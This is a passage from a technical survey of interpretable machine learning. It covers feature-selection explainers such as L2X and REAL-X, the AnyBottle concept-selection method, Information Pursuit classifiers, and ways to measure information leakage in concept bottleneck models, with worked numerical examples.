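L2X's accuracy falls to roughly the level of guessing among ten digits. The exact figure should be treated with some caution, because EVAL-X was trained with each of the 784 pixels kept half of the time. Nearly all its training images showed between 350 and 434 pixels, so it is extrapolating when it classifies an image from one pixel. But a single pixel could hardly be enough to identify ten digits under any fair test, so the 96.0% must come from something else. On synthetic data with only 11 features, Jethani and colleagues could train a separate network for each of the 2,048 subsets, and REAL-X also came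 first when evaluated with those networks.

REAL-X also selected the deciding variable for every input in the three synthetic datasets. But it selected more irrelevant features, which made up 10.7% of its selections on the first dataset, compared with 1.3% for INVASE. Two radiologists ranked four methods by whether the regions they selected in chest x-rays were sufficient to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X had 3.57.

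Training on random subsets does not expose every code, however. Suppose that of 100 film reviews, 40 contain only "good" and are positive, 40 contain only "bad" and are negative, and 20 contain both words, half of them positive. In the mixed reviews, the last sentence determines the label. A selector limited to one word reads the whole review and picks "good" if the answer is positive and "bad" if it is negative. Since 50 of the 60 reviews containing "good" are positive, EVAL-X predicts "positive" from that word, and by the same reasoning it predicts "negative" from "bad". It scores 100%, even though the explanations never include the last sentence, and without it even both words together would allow at most 90% accuracy because they don't decide the mixed reviews.

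Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) later proposed a general definition of the problem in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. They call an explanation "encoding" if it predicts the label better than the values it contains should allow. This happens because of conditional dependence, meaning that even when those values are known, the label still depends on which inputs were selected. In the example, a review that contains "good" is 83% likely to be positive, but it is certain to be positive if the selector picked "good". Puli and colleagues also found encoding in explanations written by a large language model.

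### AnyBottle: one list, chosen to match a teacher

A method that uses the same concepts for every input, whether a cat or a dog, cannot send this kind of signal. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) introduced such a method. AnyBottle starts from a trained black-box classifier, the teacher, and looks for a small set of concepts from which a linear classifier, the student, can classify inputs as well as the teacher.

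The candidates come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, from which it can approximately reconstruct the original. Each position in the long list is a feature, which ideally responds to one recognisable pattern. For images, AnyBottle's autoencoder turns the 512 numbers describing each small patch into 8,192 features, of which 12 are active at a time. A feature's score for the whole image is its strongest response in any patch.

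The autoencoder learns from images without labels, so its features have no names. An automated agent names only the selected features, by looking at the images that activate them most and by generating and editing other images. The names can be wrong. One feature that the agent named "fuel nozzle" also responds to what are probably chainsaw handles.

Before selection, Stammer and colleagues adjust the autoencoder to the task, so that the teacher gives similar answers when it receives the reconstructed embeddings. The search then adds one concept per round:

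1. Predict the teacher's outputs from the kept concepts by least squares. The part of the outputs that this prediction misses is the residual, R.
2. Take the 200 images with the largest residuals. In each, find the patches that matter to the teacher's output but not to the student's.
3. Shortlist up to 30 features that respond strongly to these patches in several images.
4. Score each candidate j on the shortlist as sⱼ = ‖cⱼᵀR‖ / ‖cⱼ‖, where cⱼ lists its scores on all the images, and add the candidate with the highest sⱼ.
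5. Retrain the student, and stop once its accuracy is close enough to the teacher's or no longer improves.

The least-squares fit includes a constant column, which is a made-up concept with the value 1 for every image. The table below shows why, using four images and the teacher's output for one class, before any concept has been kept.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Score without constant | Score with constant |
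|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's output | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | – | – |
| "Daylight" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8.00 | 0 |
| "Fur" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7.07 | 1.41 |

Without the constant, the residual is the output itself, and "daylight" ranks first because it matches the average of 4, although it is the same in every image. Including the constant subtracts that average and leaves a residual of 1, 1, −1 and −1, so "daylight" scores zero and "fur" ranks first.

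When the search ends, AnyBottle trains the student again to predict from the first few concepts alone, much as the Matryoshka models do. Both this step and the search for patches use the true labels. The finished student is therefore a new classifier whose concepts were chosen for their fit to the teacher, and it can correctly classify inputs that the teacher gets wrong.

### Accuracy, list length and ablations

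Stammer and colleagues tested AnyBottle on six image tasks. Consistency measures how similar in meaning a concept's most strongly activating patches are, averaged over the kept concepts.

| Task | Concepts kept | Accuracy relative to teacher (percentage points) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (10 everyday classes) | 34 | +0.3 | 0.442 |
| Dogs-10 (breeds) | 37 | −1.8 | 0.341 |
| Machines-15 | 110 | +0.3 | 0.399 |
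| Mixed-20 (animals and machines) | 76 | −0.3 | 0.431 |
| Flowers-102 | 166 | +1.1 | 0.274 |
| ISIC-7 (skin lesions) | 447 | −2.2 | 0.288 |

AnyBottle needed fewer concepts than each of four other annotation-free bottleneck methods on five of the six tasks. But it did not use the score to choose all of them. For the last four tasks in the table, the search began with one concept per class, picked by a simpler rule. These starting concepts could make up as many as 102 of the 166 flower concepts.

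To see what each part of the search contributes, Stammer and colleagues removed the parts one after another. The averages over the six tasks are:

| Version | Concepts | Consistency | Accuracy relative to teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full search | 145.0 | 0.362 | −0.4 |
| Without filtering the candidates | 165.7 | 0.345 | −0.9 |
| Also without the search for patches | 190.5 | 0.314 | −1.3 |
| Random choice instead of the score | 231.3 | 0.272 | −2.1 |

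The differences in accuracy come almost entirely from the skin lesion task, where random choice trails the teacher by 11.7 points. On the other five tasks, the average gap to the teacher is 0.1 points for both the full search and random choice. Random choice needs 192 concepts to reach that accuracy, while the full search needs 85, so the score's main benefit on ordinary photographs is a shorter and more coherent list. This fits the earlier finding that a linear classifier can do well on CLIP similarities to random phrases, given enough of them.

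Adjusting the autoencoder also matters. Without that step, Imagenette needs 81 concepts instead of 34, and accuracy on the skin lesions is 12.4 points below the teacher's instead of 2.2.

Selecting concepts to match a teacher's output can miss useful information when the teacher is weak. In one test with text, the teacher was a small language model that classified sentences from medical abstracts by which of five parts they came from. It was right about 28% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. With 23 concepts, the student reached 43.8%. A linear classifier trained on the true labels with all the autoencoder's features reached 70.9%, so the features contained much more information about the task than a search guided by this teacher could find.

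These results are new and come from one team. Stammer and colleagues disclose that they used AI tools to write code for AnyBottle and the methods it is compared with, and that they did not review or test all of that code.

### When a residual score tracks conditional mutual information

AnyBottle's score involves no entropies, but it is related to conditional mutual information. If a candidate C, the output Y and the kept concepts Z are jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve, then

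I(C;Y|Z) = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²).

Here ρ is the correlation between C and Y after subtracting from each its best linear prediction based on Z. The candidate with the strongest correlation, positive or negative, therefore adds the most information.

AnyBottle models its search on orthogonal matching pursuit, an older procedure for building up a signal from a few components. In *Information Maximization Perspective of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit with Applications to Explainable AI*, Chattopadhyay, Pilgrim and Vidal (2023) compared this procedure with Information Pursuit, which asks one question at a time and picks each by conditional mutual information. They multiplied the signal and the components by the same random Gaussian vector, which makes the results jointly Gaussian. Information Pursuit then picks the component whose remainder correlates most strongly with the signal's remainder, where a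 remainder is what is left after subtracting the part explained by the components already picked. Orthogonal matching pursuit does almost the same but doesn't divide by the length of the candidate's remainder.

The omission penalises candidates that overlap with the kept set. Suppose the kept concepts explain 90% of the variance of candidate P, and the remainder of P correlates at 0.9 with the residual. Candidate Q is unrelated to the kept concepts and correlates at 0.4 with the residual. If both candidates are centred on zero and scaled to length 1, P's remainder has length √0.1, or 0.316. P then scores 0.316 × 0.9 = 0.28, below Q's 0.40, even though in the Gaussian case P would add 1.20 bits and Q only 0.13.

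Chattopadhyay and colleagues found in simulations that the two rules recovered the right components almost equally often. The simulations used randomly generated components, which tend to overlap little. Concepts often overlap a great deal, so the difference between the rules could matter more for them.

AnyBottle also divides by the length of the vector of a candidate's raw scores, without first subtracting their mean. For a yes-or-no concept with base rate p, this multiplies the correlation by √(1 − p). If 90% of photographs are indoors and the rest outdoors, "outdoors" scores three times as high as "indoors", although the two carry identical information. The effect is small among rare concepts, and most features of a sparse autoencoder are rare.

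Correlation with the residual is no guide at all to mutual information when the output depends on a combination of concepts. In the exclusive-or example with the headlights, the right headlight adds a full bit of information once the left one is in the kept set, but its correlation with the residual is still zero, because a lit right headlight makes "yes" more likely in half of the photographs and less likely in the other half. AnyBottle could find this rule only if the autoencoder happened to have a feature for "exactly one headlight lit".

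### The teacher's reasons

Most of AnyBottle's results compare the student's accuracy with the teacher's, which is a weaker test than fidelity. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on as many as 20% of the inputs.

Even if the student and teacher agreed perfectly, they might not use the same concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask for explanations of a network that are causal and that evidence could refute, but many different causes can produce the same outputs. Stammer and colleagues warn that if a teacher relies on a shortcut, such as a background that happens to go with a class, the student may reproduce it. The student may also reach the same answers using different concepts, which would not reveal the shortcut.

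The search for patches offers some protection because it favours concepts found where the teacher's output is sensitive. But one patch can contain several properties. Suppose a teacher recognises a breed by its grey colour, and grey colour and thick fur always occur together in the data. The two concepts then have identical values and appear in the same patches, so AnyBottle may keep "thick fur" instead of "grey colour". The agent that names the concepts makes edits that could separate them, such as recolouring a dog, but it records how each edit changes the concept's score, not how it changes the teacher's output.

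## Choosing the next concept for a single input: Information Pursuit

AnyBottle keeps one list of concepts for all inputs, so an easy photograph gets as long an explanation as a hard one. Information Pursuit builds a separate list for each input by asking one question at a time, as in a game of twenty questions. Donald Geman and Bruno Jedynak introduced it in 1996 to track roads in satellite images. Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable by Design*, turned it into a classifier whose questions and answers serve as the explanation.

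### Picking the next question

The user supplies a set Q of questions about the input, such as "Does the bird have a yellow belly?" The first question is the one whose answer has the highest mutual information with the class Y, so it is the same for every input. After k answers about an input x, the next question is

qₖ₊₁ = argmax I(q(X);Y | q₁(x), …, qₖ(x)),

where argmax picks the question q in Q with the highest value. The conditional mutual information used so far averages over all the values that the known concepts can take. Here the condition is one particular set of answers, so only inputs that share those answers with x count.

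Questioning stops when no remaining question would provide more than a small amount of information, or when one class is probable enough, for example 99%. The prediction is the most probable class given the answers.

In the slippery-road example, with the classifier's output as Y, the first question is whether the road is wet. If the answer is yes, the output is certain and the questions stop. If it is no, the output depends only on ice, so the next question is about ice. The explanation contains one concept for half of the photographs and two for the other half, and it never includes umbrellas.

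These explanations are sufficient for the prediction, but they can omit other causes. If a road is both wet and icy, the explanation is just "wet road", even though the classifier would still answer "yes" if the road were only icy. A loose stopping rule can also leave out a rare concept. Of the photographs without a wet road, 90% get a "no", so a program that stops at 90% confidence would never ask about ice.

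### Why the first version modelled every answer

A decision tree estimates mutual information by counting the training examples that share the answers so far, but those examples soon run out. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore trained a generative model to estimate the joint probability of all the answers and the class, and used it to calculate the mutual information.

Earlier versions of Information Pursuit assumed that answers are independent within each class, which is also what mRMR assumes. The 2022 version assumes independence only once both the class and a list of hidden variables, z, are known:

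p(answers, z, y) = p(y) p(z) Π p(q(x)|z, y).

The hidden variables, z, can represent influences such as lighting or camera position, which affect many answers at once. A variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns such variables from data, estimates the probabilities. Before each question, the program draws many values of z that fit the answers so far and uses them to predict all the remaining answers. It draws these values by repeatedly moving z towards values that make the known answers more probable, adding random noise each time. This took about 47 seconds per question on small images of handwritten digits.

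### Training a questioner instead

Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions*, pointed out that the procedure only needs to know which question is best. They replaced the generative model with two networks, a questioner and a predictor, and trained them together:

1. Take a training input and reveal its answers to a random set of questions. This is the history.
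2. The questioner reads the history and picks one more question.
3. The predictor reads the history and the new answer, and estimates the probability of each class.
4. Adjust both networks so that the correct class gets a higher probability.

For a history s, the average loss (cross-entropy, in bits) is

H(Y|s) − I(q(X);Y|s) + the predictor's error.

The first term is the same whichever question comes next, so with a perfect predictor, the most informative question gives the lowest loss. In the slippery-road example, the questioner would learn to select the question about the wet road first.

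Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove that the best questioner picks the same question as Information Pursuit, except when questions tie. The proof requires the input to determine every answer, and it covers only histories with positive probability during training. It also assumes the best questioner and predictor among all possible functions, which real networks trained on limited data can only approximate.

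Covering the histories is hard because 312 questions have more than 10⁹³ subsets, and a random subset rarely resembles the questions a good questioner would ask. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore trained first on random histories and then on histories that the current questioner generated. The trained questioner takes 0.11 seconds per question on the digits, about 400 times faster than the first version.

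### Number of questions and accuracy

The table compares the two versions on five tasks. For birds, the questions are the 312 yes-or-no attributes, answered by a network that looks at the photograph. For news, each question is whether a headline and its short description contain a given word. For the other three tasks, each question reveals a patch of three by three pixels, so those results provide little evidence about named concepts.

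| Task | Questions available | Asked (2022) | Accuracy (2022) | Asked (2023) | Accuracy (2023) | Black box on the whole input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 312 | 14.7 | 76.7% | 18.8 | 75.2% | 82.7% |
| News topics | 1,000 | 199.3 | 71.2% | 195.9 | 67.2% | 86.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 676 | 5.2 | 96.8% | 6.3 | 97.1% | 99.8% |
| Japanese characters | 676 | 12.9 | 91.0% | 20.3 | 91.6% | 98.8% |
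| Clothing | 676 | 14.5 | 85.6% | 19.4 | 87.2% | 96.7% |

Stopping early barely lowers accuracy on the birds, since the 2022 version reaches only 76.8% with all 312 answers. A black-box network given the same answers reaches 76.3%, so the gap to 82.7% comes from the questions and the quality of their answers. The order of the questions also matters. The 2023 version's accuracy on the birds, averaged over all explanation lengths, is 0.716, compared with 0.557 when questions are chosen at random.

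In one of the bird explanations, the model identifies a great crested flycatcher. The first five answers show that the bird is shaped like a perching bird and has an all-purpose beak and a yellow belly, but no yellow on its throat or upperparts, which leaves four likely species. The sixth answer, about a black breast, rules out two of them, and the seventh, about the colour of the back, rules out the tropical kingbird. After nine questions, the model is 99% confident.

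The news explanations are too long to read. Each question asks whether a text contains one of 1,000 words, and a headline with its description contains 8.6 of them on average, so nearly every answer is "no". Asking about a word that appears in 0.86% of the texts provides at most 0.07 bits, while telling ten equally common topics apart takes 3.32 bits. Chattopadhyay and colleagues illustrated one chain of 125 questions by showing only the 20 that changed the class probabilities most, which amounts to a second selection.

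The generative model has a slight advantage when data are scarce. On two medical datasets with about 500 training patients each, a rival method with a generative model diagnosed 72.6% and 81.1% of cases correctly after 20 questions, compared with 70.6% and 80.6% for the variational version. On a much larger set of synthetic patients with 200 possible diseases, the variational version diagnosed 68.1% correctly, compared with 55.6% for the rival method.

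### Questions from GPT-3, answers from CLIP

Both versions need someone to write the questions and label the training data with answers. *Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Multimodal Models for Interpretable Predictions* (Chan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-3 to list visual attributes of each class and CLIP's similarity scores as the answers. It compares the result with Label-free CBM, a bottleneck model that also takes its concepts from GPT-3 but filters them before training.

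With 30 questions, Chan and colleagues' method classified 94.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 86.4% for Label-free CBM. It did worse than Label-free CBM on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet (67.1% against 72.0%) and on the bird images (63.6% against 74.3%), which they attribute to noisy answers from CLIP. On three other datasets, it needed 2% to 5% as many concepts as LaBo to reach comparable accuracy. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of choosing questions, because the method's predictor is a nonlinear network, while Label-free CBM and LaBo use a linear layer.

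Chan and colleagues argue that Information Pursuit makes filtering unnecessary. Once the answer to "Is this bird tiny?" is known, "Is this bird small?" adds almost nothing, so the questioner will skip it. They also argue that a question naming a class, such as "Is it a blue jay?", provides very little information when there are 200 equally likely species. That is true for the first question, but not for later ones. If only the blue jay and one other equally likely species are left, the question provides a full bit, as much as any question could. The explanation would then end by restating the prediction, so it still makes sense to filter out class names.

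Inaccurate answers are a larger problem. On the bird data, after Chan and colleagues converted CLIP's scores to yes or no, the answers matched the annotations 88.2% of the time. Always giving the more common answer for each concept would be right about 90% of the time, because the rarer value of an average bird concept occurs about a tenth of the time in the data of Koh and colleagues. Even if every answer had an independent 88.2% chance of being correct, a chain of 15 answers would contain no errors only 15% of the time. Chan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the noise has little impact on interpretability.

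### Chest radiology reports

In *IP-CRR*, Ge, Chan and colleagues (2025) applied the variational version to written chest x-ray reports. They used language models to extract over 590,000 short facts from existing reports, then grouped these into 520 representative facts, such as "moderate size hiatal hernia". Each representative fact becomes a question about the report, and the language model Flan-T5 answers "yes", "no" or "unknown".

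The next table gives the average precision for six findings. Average precision is 1 if the model ranks every report with the finding above every report without it. CXR-BERT is a black-box language model that Ge and colleagues fine-tuned for the task.

| Finding | Information Pursuit | Concept bottleneck model | CXR-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 0.972 | 0.947 | 0.984 |
| Support devices | 0.959 | 0.934 | 0.970 |
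| Pleural effusion | 0.925 | 0.874 | 0.962 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.892 | 0.791 | 0.964 |
| Calcified aorta | 0.578 | 0.345 | 0.992 |
| Pneumonia | 0.468 | 0.432 | 0.641 |

These figures use the answers to all 520 questions, so they do not test the selection of questions. The advantage over the bottleneck model probably comes from the nonlinear predictor. The results on lung opacity are better evidence for the selection, because 30 questions were enough for an average precision of nearly 0.95, and 100 for 0.97.

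For a calcified aorta, the method performs far worse than CXR-BERT even with 520 answers. Either the list lacks the right questions or Flan-T5 answers them badly, and reordering the questions could not fix either problem. Ge and colleagues do not report how often Flan-T5's answers are correct. An "unknown" is also hard to interpret, because radiologists may not mention parts of the body that look normal. The predictor can learn from these omissions, but a reader who sees "unknown" in the explanation would not know whether it counted for or against the finding.

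Ge and colleagues' standard rule was to stop at 85% confidence or after 200 questions. For a finding present in fewer than 15% of reports, an accurate predictor would be more than 85% confident that the finding was absent before the first question. They counteracted this by giving the rarer answer more weight during training, but the weighting also shifts the predictor's probabilities away from the true frequencies, so a prediction made with 85% confidence no longer has an 85% chance of being right.

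### Why the choice of questions cannot carry a code

A selector that sees the whole input can signal the class through the features it picks, which was the objection to L2X. Information Pursuit prevents this by choosing each question based only on the earlier answers. The predictor already has those answers, so the choice of the next question and the decision to stop give it no new information. For example, photographs of a cat and a dog get the same first question, and they get different second questions only if their first answers differ.

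The film reviews from the previous section show the difference. Suppose the program can check only for the words "good" and "bad", and starts with "good". If the word is absent, the review is negative. If it is present, the program checks for "bad". A fifth of the reviews contain both words, and for these the program can only guess, so its accuracy is 90%. The selector that read the whole review reached 100%.

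The answers can still carry extra information. If a network uses the whole photograph to answer "Is the belly yellow?", other evidence about the species could influence its score. CLIP's answers leave more room for this because a continuous score can hold more information than a yes or no.

### Where the questions go wrong

Finding the shortest set of question chains is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Information Pursuit looks only one question ahead, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe the lack of a general guarantee on its length as an open problem. They prove that the average number of questions is at most one more than the class entropy in bits if the user can ask about any grouping of the classes. For 200 equally common species, that would be at most 8.64 questions. Real attributes do not provide every grouping of the species, and the program needed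 14.7 questions.

Looking only one step ahead fails for exclusive-or rules. In the headlight example, a program that stops when no question is informative would stop immediately, while one that runs until it reaches high confidence would pick questions arbitrarily until it reached one of the headlights, and then pick the other. With 100 irrelevant concepts on the list, this would take about 35 questions on average. The variational version has the same weakness because its training scores each question only by the prediction that immediately follows.

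Unusual inputs are also difficult because they produce combinations of answers that few training examples share. Both networks then have to extrapolate, and a confidence of 99% may not be justified. Users may want an explanation most in these cases.

Wrong answers affect the explanation more than the accuracy. Because the predictor trains on answers from the network or CLIP, it can learn how reliable they are, but the user still reads a false statement about the image. A wrong answer can also lead to the wrong follow-up questions. In one example from Chan and colleagues, the model mistook an aeroplane for a ship, partly because CLIP's score for "a nest" was too high. Lowering the score by hand corrected the prediction, though this helps only a user who notices the error.

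### Explaining an existing classifier

In all four studies, the target is the true label. The questions and answers explain the prediction of Information Pursuit's own predictor, which had no other information about the input. They do not explain a separate classifier, even one that makes the same prediction.

To explain an existing classifier, one would train the questioner and predictor on its outputs, as in the slippery-road example. Each chain would then contain enough answers to predict the classifier's output, and fidelity would be the share of correct predictions. But the choice of questions would still depend on associations in the data. If umbrellas appeared in exactly the photographs with wet roads, the questions about umbrellas and wet roads would tie as the most informative. The program could ask about umbrellas, then about ice if there were none, and predict every output correctly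 even though the classifier never uses umbrellas.

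## Leakage: predicted concepts that carry extra information about the label

Leakage is information about the label that a predicted concept score carries but the true concept does not. It can distort any ranking computed from predicted scores, because a concept may rank high for information unrelated to its name.

### How a score can identify the species

The first example had four equally common species, two with a red breast and two without. Suppose a network gives all birds of the same species the same score for "red breast".

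| Species | Red breast | Predicted score | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.8 | yes |
| B | yes | 0.7 | yes |
| C | no | 0.3 | no |
| D | no | 0.2 | no |

Every score rounds to the correct value, so the network's concept accuracy is 100%. The true concept provides 1 bit of information about the species, but the score provides 2 bits, because a score of 0.8 always means species A and 0.7 always means species B.

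Joint training encourages such differences. It trains the concept network and the final layer together by minimising the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. Suppose no other concept separates A from B. If both species get a score of 0.99, the final layer cannot distinguish them, and the label loss is 1 bit per photograph. Lowering B's score to 0.95 adds log₂(0.99/0.95) = 0.059 bits to the concept loss for photographs of B, or 0.030 bits averaged over the two species. If the final layer learns to use the difference, leakage lowers the total loss unless λ is above about 33. A smaller difference would add even less to the concept loss.

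Increasing λ reduces leakage, but only up to a point. In the experiments in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025), leakage levelled off above zero. When λ was about 10 or more, the models began to learn the labels badly or to leak more.

Two studies from 2021 gave early demonstrations. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, by Margeloiu and colleagues, used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that influence a network's output. The maps showed that a network can predict a concept accurately without relying only on that concept's features, according to Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026). In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei and colleagues showed that a final layer can use the extra information in continuous scores. They also found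 weaker leakage in yes-or-no scores, according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025).

Margeloiu and colleagues recommended independent training, which trains the final layer only on the true concepts. Sequential training uses the predicted concept scores instead, so the final layer can use any extra information they carry about the species. This might be one reason the sequentially trained Matryoshka model did so well with 16 concepts.

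### An irrelevant concept at the top of the ranking

Suppose a dataset contains two equally common bird species, A and B. Long beaks occur in 90% of A and 10% of B, and a network detects them perfectly, with a score of 1 for a long beak and 0 otherwise. Half of each species faces left, so "facing left" carries no information about the species. The network's scores for "facing left" are 0.9 for left-facing birds of species A and 0.2 for right-facing ones. For species B, they are 0.8 and 0.1.

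| Concept | Information from true values (bits) | From rounded scores | From predicted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long beak | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Facing left | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A ranking computed from the predicted scores puts "facing left" first, although the true concept carries no information about the species. The Matryoshka ranking avoids this error because it uses annotated labels. LaBo can make this error because it ranks phrases by CLIP's similarity scores.

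Mutual information measures all the information a score carries about the label, which can be more than a particular classifier can use. A linear layer with only the "facing left" score could get at most 75% of these birds right, because the two species alternate when the birds are ordered by score. But if the list also contains "facing right", with clean scores of 0 and 1, the layer can add 0.7 times that score to the first one. The total is then 0.9 for every bird of species A and 0.8 for every bird of species B. The classifier could therefore identify the species of every bird from two irrelevant concepts, without using the beak.

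### Two ways to measure the extra information

Makonnen and colleagues measure what all the predicted scores, Ĉ, reveal about the label once all the true concepts, C, are known:

I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C).

Parisini and colleagues instead compare each predicted score with its own true concept. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ;Y) − I(Cᵢ;Y)] / H(Y)),

and the score for a model is the average over its concepts. For "facing left" it is 1, the maximum, and for "long beak" it is 0. The conditional measure gives 0.469 bits for the same example, because the true beak concept already provides the other 0.531.

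One of the two measures can also show leakage when the other shows none. In the four-species example, the score for "red breast" happens to encode beak length, because only A and C have long beaks.

| Concepts on the list | I(Y;Ĉ\|C) | CTL for "red breast" |
|---|---|---|
| Red breast | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| Red breast, long beak | 0 bits | 0.5 |

With both concepts on the list, their true values identify the species, so the conditional measure is zero whatever the scores contain. The same is true of the bird photographs with all 112 concepts. Parisini and colleagues trained a final layer on the true concepts and it identified every species, so almost no uncertainty remains for leakage to reduce. The conditional measure detects information from outside the list. The comparison has to be made concept by concept to show whether a score carries information beyond its own concept.

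That comparison can also miss errors, because it subtracts amounts of information regardless of what the information is about. If the "red breast" detector responded to long beaks instead, it would still provide 1 bit about the four species, and its CTL would be 0. Concept accuracy would reveal this particular error, since the detector would be right only half the time.

Parisini and colleagues also define interconcept leakage, which measures whether two predicted scores share more information than the two true concepts do:

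ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ;Ĉⱼ)/√(H(Ĉᵢ)H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ)/√(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ))).

Under Espinosa Zarlenga's definition, leakage occurs when a predicted score shares more information with a different true concept than its own true concept does, that is, when I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ) with i ≠ j. If i and j were the same, the right-hand side would be the concept's entropy, which the left-hand side can never exceed. The choice of definition matters if, for example, poor lighting lowers two scores together. The scores then share information, which raises ICL, even if neither score reveals anything about the other true concept.

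### Estimating and validating the measures

Makonnen and colleagues estimate their measure with two classifiers. One predicts the label from the true concepts, and the other also receives the predicted scores. The estimate is the first classifier's average loss minus the second's. True mutual information is never negative, but the estimate can be, because the second classifier has more inputs and may overfit.

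They tested the measure on synthetic data, controlling how many input features could reach the scores without passing through the true concepts. The estimates generally fell as this number fell. Boosted decision trees (XGBoost) gave the most stable estimates, while random forests often gave negative ones. In a preliminary test on a trained bottleneck model, the estimate fell as λ rose. These tests show that the measure usually rises and falls with leakage, but not that its value in bits is correct.

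Parisini and colleagues use an estimator based on the distances between neighbouring data points, so they do not have to train any classifiers. They validated their scores on five families of data, including the bird photographs and a set of skin lesions. As a reference, they gave the true concepts to a model's final layer and measured how much less accurate it was than a final layer trained on true concepts. Both models in one pair predicted every concept and label correctly, but one lost no accuracy in this test and the other lost 67 percentage points. Both leakage scores distinguished the two models.

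The table shows how three measures correlate with this loss of accuracy. The third, the oracle impurity score (OIS), is an older measure computed by training a small network to predict each true concept from every other concept's score.

| Data | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six synthetic datasets | 0.54 to 0.84 | 0.48 to 0.86 | 0.27 to 0.82 |
| Birds | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

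CTL has a higher correlation than OIS on all eight datasets. ICL has a slightly lower correlation than OIS on three of the synthetic datasets in Parisini and colleagues' results, although they claim it is higher on all eight. On the skin lesions, CTL's correlation is 0.49, so it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. OIS has a more basic fault because it was well above zero for models trained independently with yes-or-no scores, which Parisini and colleagues regard as free of leakage by construction.

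The same study found several causes of leakage. Removing concepts that the task needs increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a linear final layer for a nonlinear task increased it in 7 of 9, presumably because the concept network has to compute the part of the rule that the final layer cannot.

### Starting from the least relevant concepts

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, use a test without any entropies:

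1. Order the concepts by the correlation of their true values with the label, lowest first.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the true values of the first concept, and another from its predicted scores.
3. Record how much better the second classifier does (its F1 score minus that of the first), counting negative gaps as zero.
4. Repeat with the first two concepts, the first three and so on, and average the gaps.
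5. Divide by the largest average gap possible, which is 1 minus the average F1 score of the true concepts.

Suppose a list has three concepts. The classifiers trained on true values have F1 scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and those trained on predicted scores have 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. The average gap is 0.167 and the largest possible average gap is 0.3, so dividing the first by the second gives 0.56. Because of this division, small gaps can produce a high result when the true concepts already predict the label well.

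Debole and colleagues applied the test to an ordinary bottleneck model trained on human annotations and to models, including the CLIP-based Label-free CBM, that take their concepts from vision-language models.

| Model | Shapes3D | CelebA | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| LaBo | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |

On Shapes3D, a dataset of computer-generated images, the task was to detect whether a red pill-shaped object is present. Label-free CBM had an F1 score of 0.96, although CLIP's concept labels agreed poorly with the true ones (precision 0.32, recall 0.30). Much of the model's performance must therefore have come from information other than the named concepts.

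The low values for birds are weaker evidence that leakage is low. LaBo identified the species poorly, with an F1 score of 0.27, so its concept scores were unlikely to outperform the true concepts, and the test counts any shortfall as zero. The order of the concepts is also questionable, because correlation requires a numerical label and species numbers are arbitrary. A linear classifier may also miss information that a nonlinear final layer could use, as the "facing left" scores show.

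### Predictions that bypass the concept scores

Low leakage is not evidence that a model uses its concepts to predict the label. For example, an energy-based concept bottleneck model (ECBM) detects the concepts from an encoding of the image. It also uses that encoding to predict the label until someone corrects a concept. Its concept scores could match the true concepts perfectly, and so have no leakage, even if the label prediction came from other information in the encoding.

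Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, studied this model on images of fictional robots, whose type depends on their body parts by a known rule. When the list of concepts was incomplete, the model was 8 percentage points more accurate if trained without the concept part of its loss, so its encoding supported label prediction better when it did not have to learn the concepts.

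Concept embedding models can also leak information. They learn two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mix them according to the concept's predicted probability. The final layer takes the mixed vectors as input, and each can hold far more information than a single number. Parisini and colleagues found that stronger concept supervision removed leakage from the probabilities but increased the information each concept's vector carried about other concepts. They also cite an earlier result on the bird photographs, where removing up to 90% of the concepts barely changed this kind of model's accuracy.

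Embeddings can also contain information in a form that a classifier trained on familiar examples can't use reliably. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a concept embedding model on robots with six types of feet and tested it on ten. A classifier trained on the embeddings of robots with unseen feet could tell whether those feet were pointed or flat with 99% accuracy, but one trained on the familiar types was only 30% to 90% accurate on the unseen ones.

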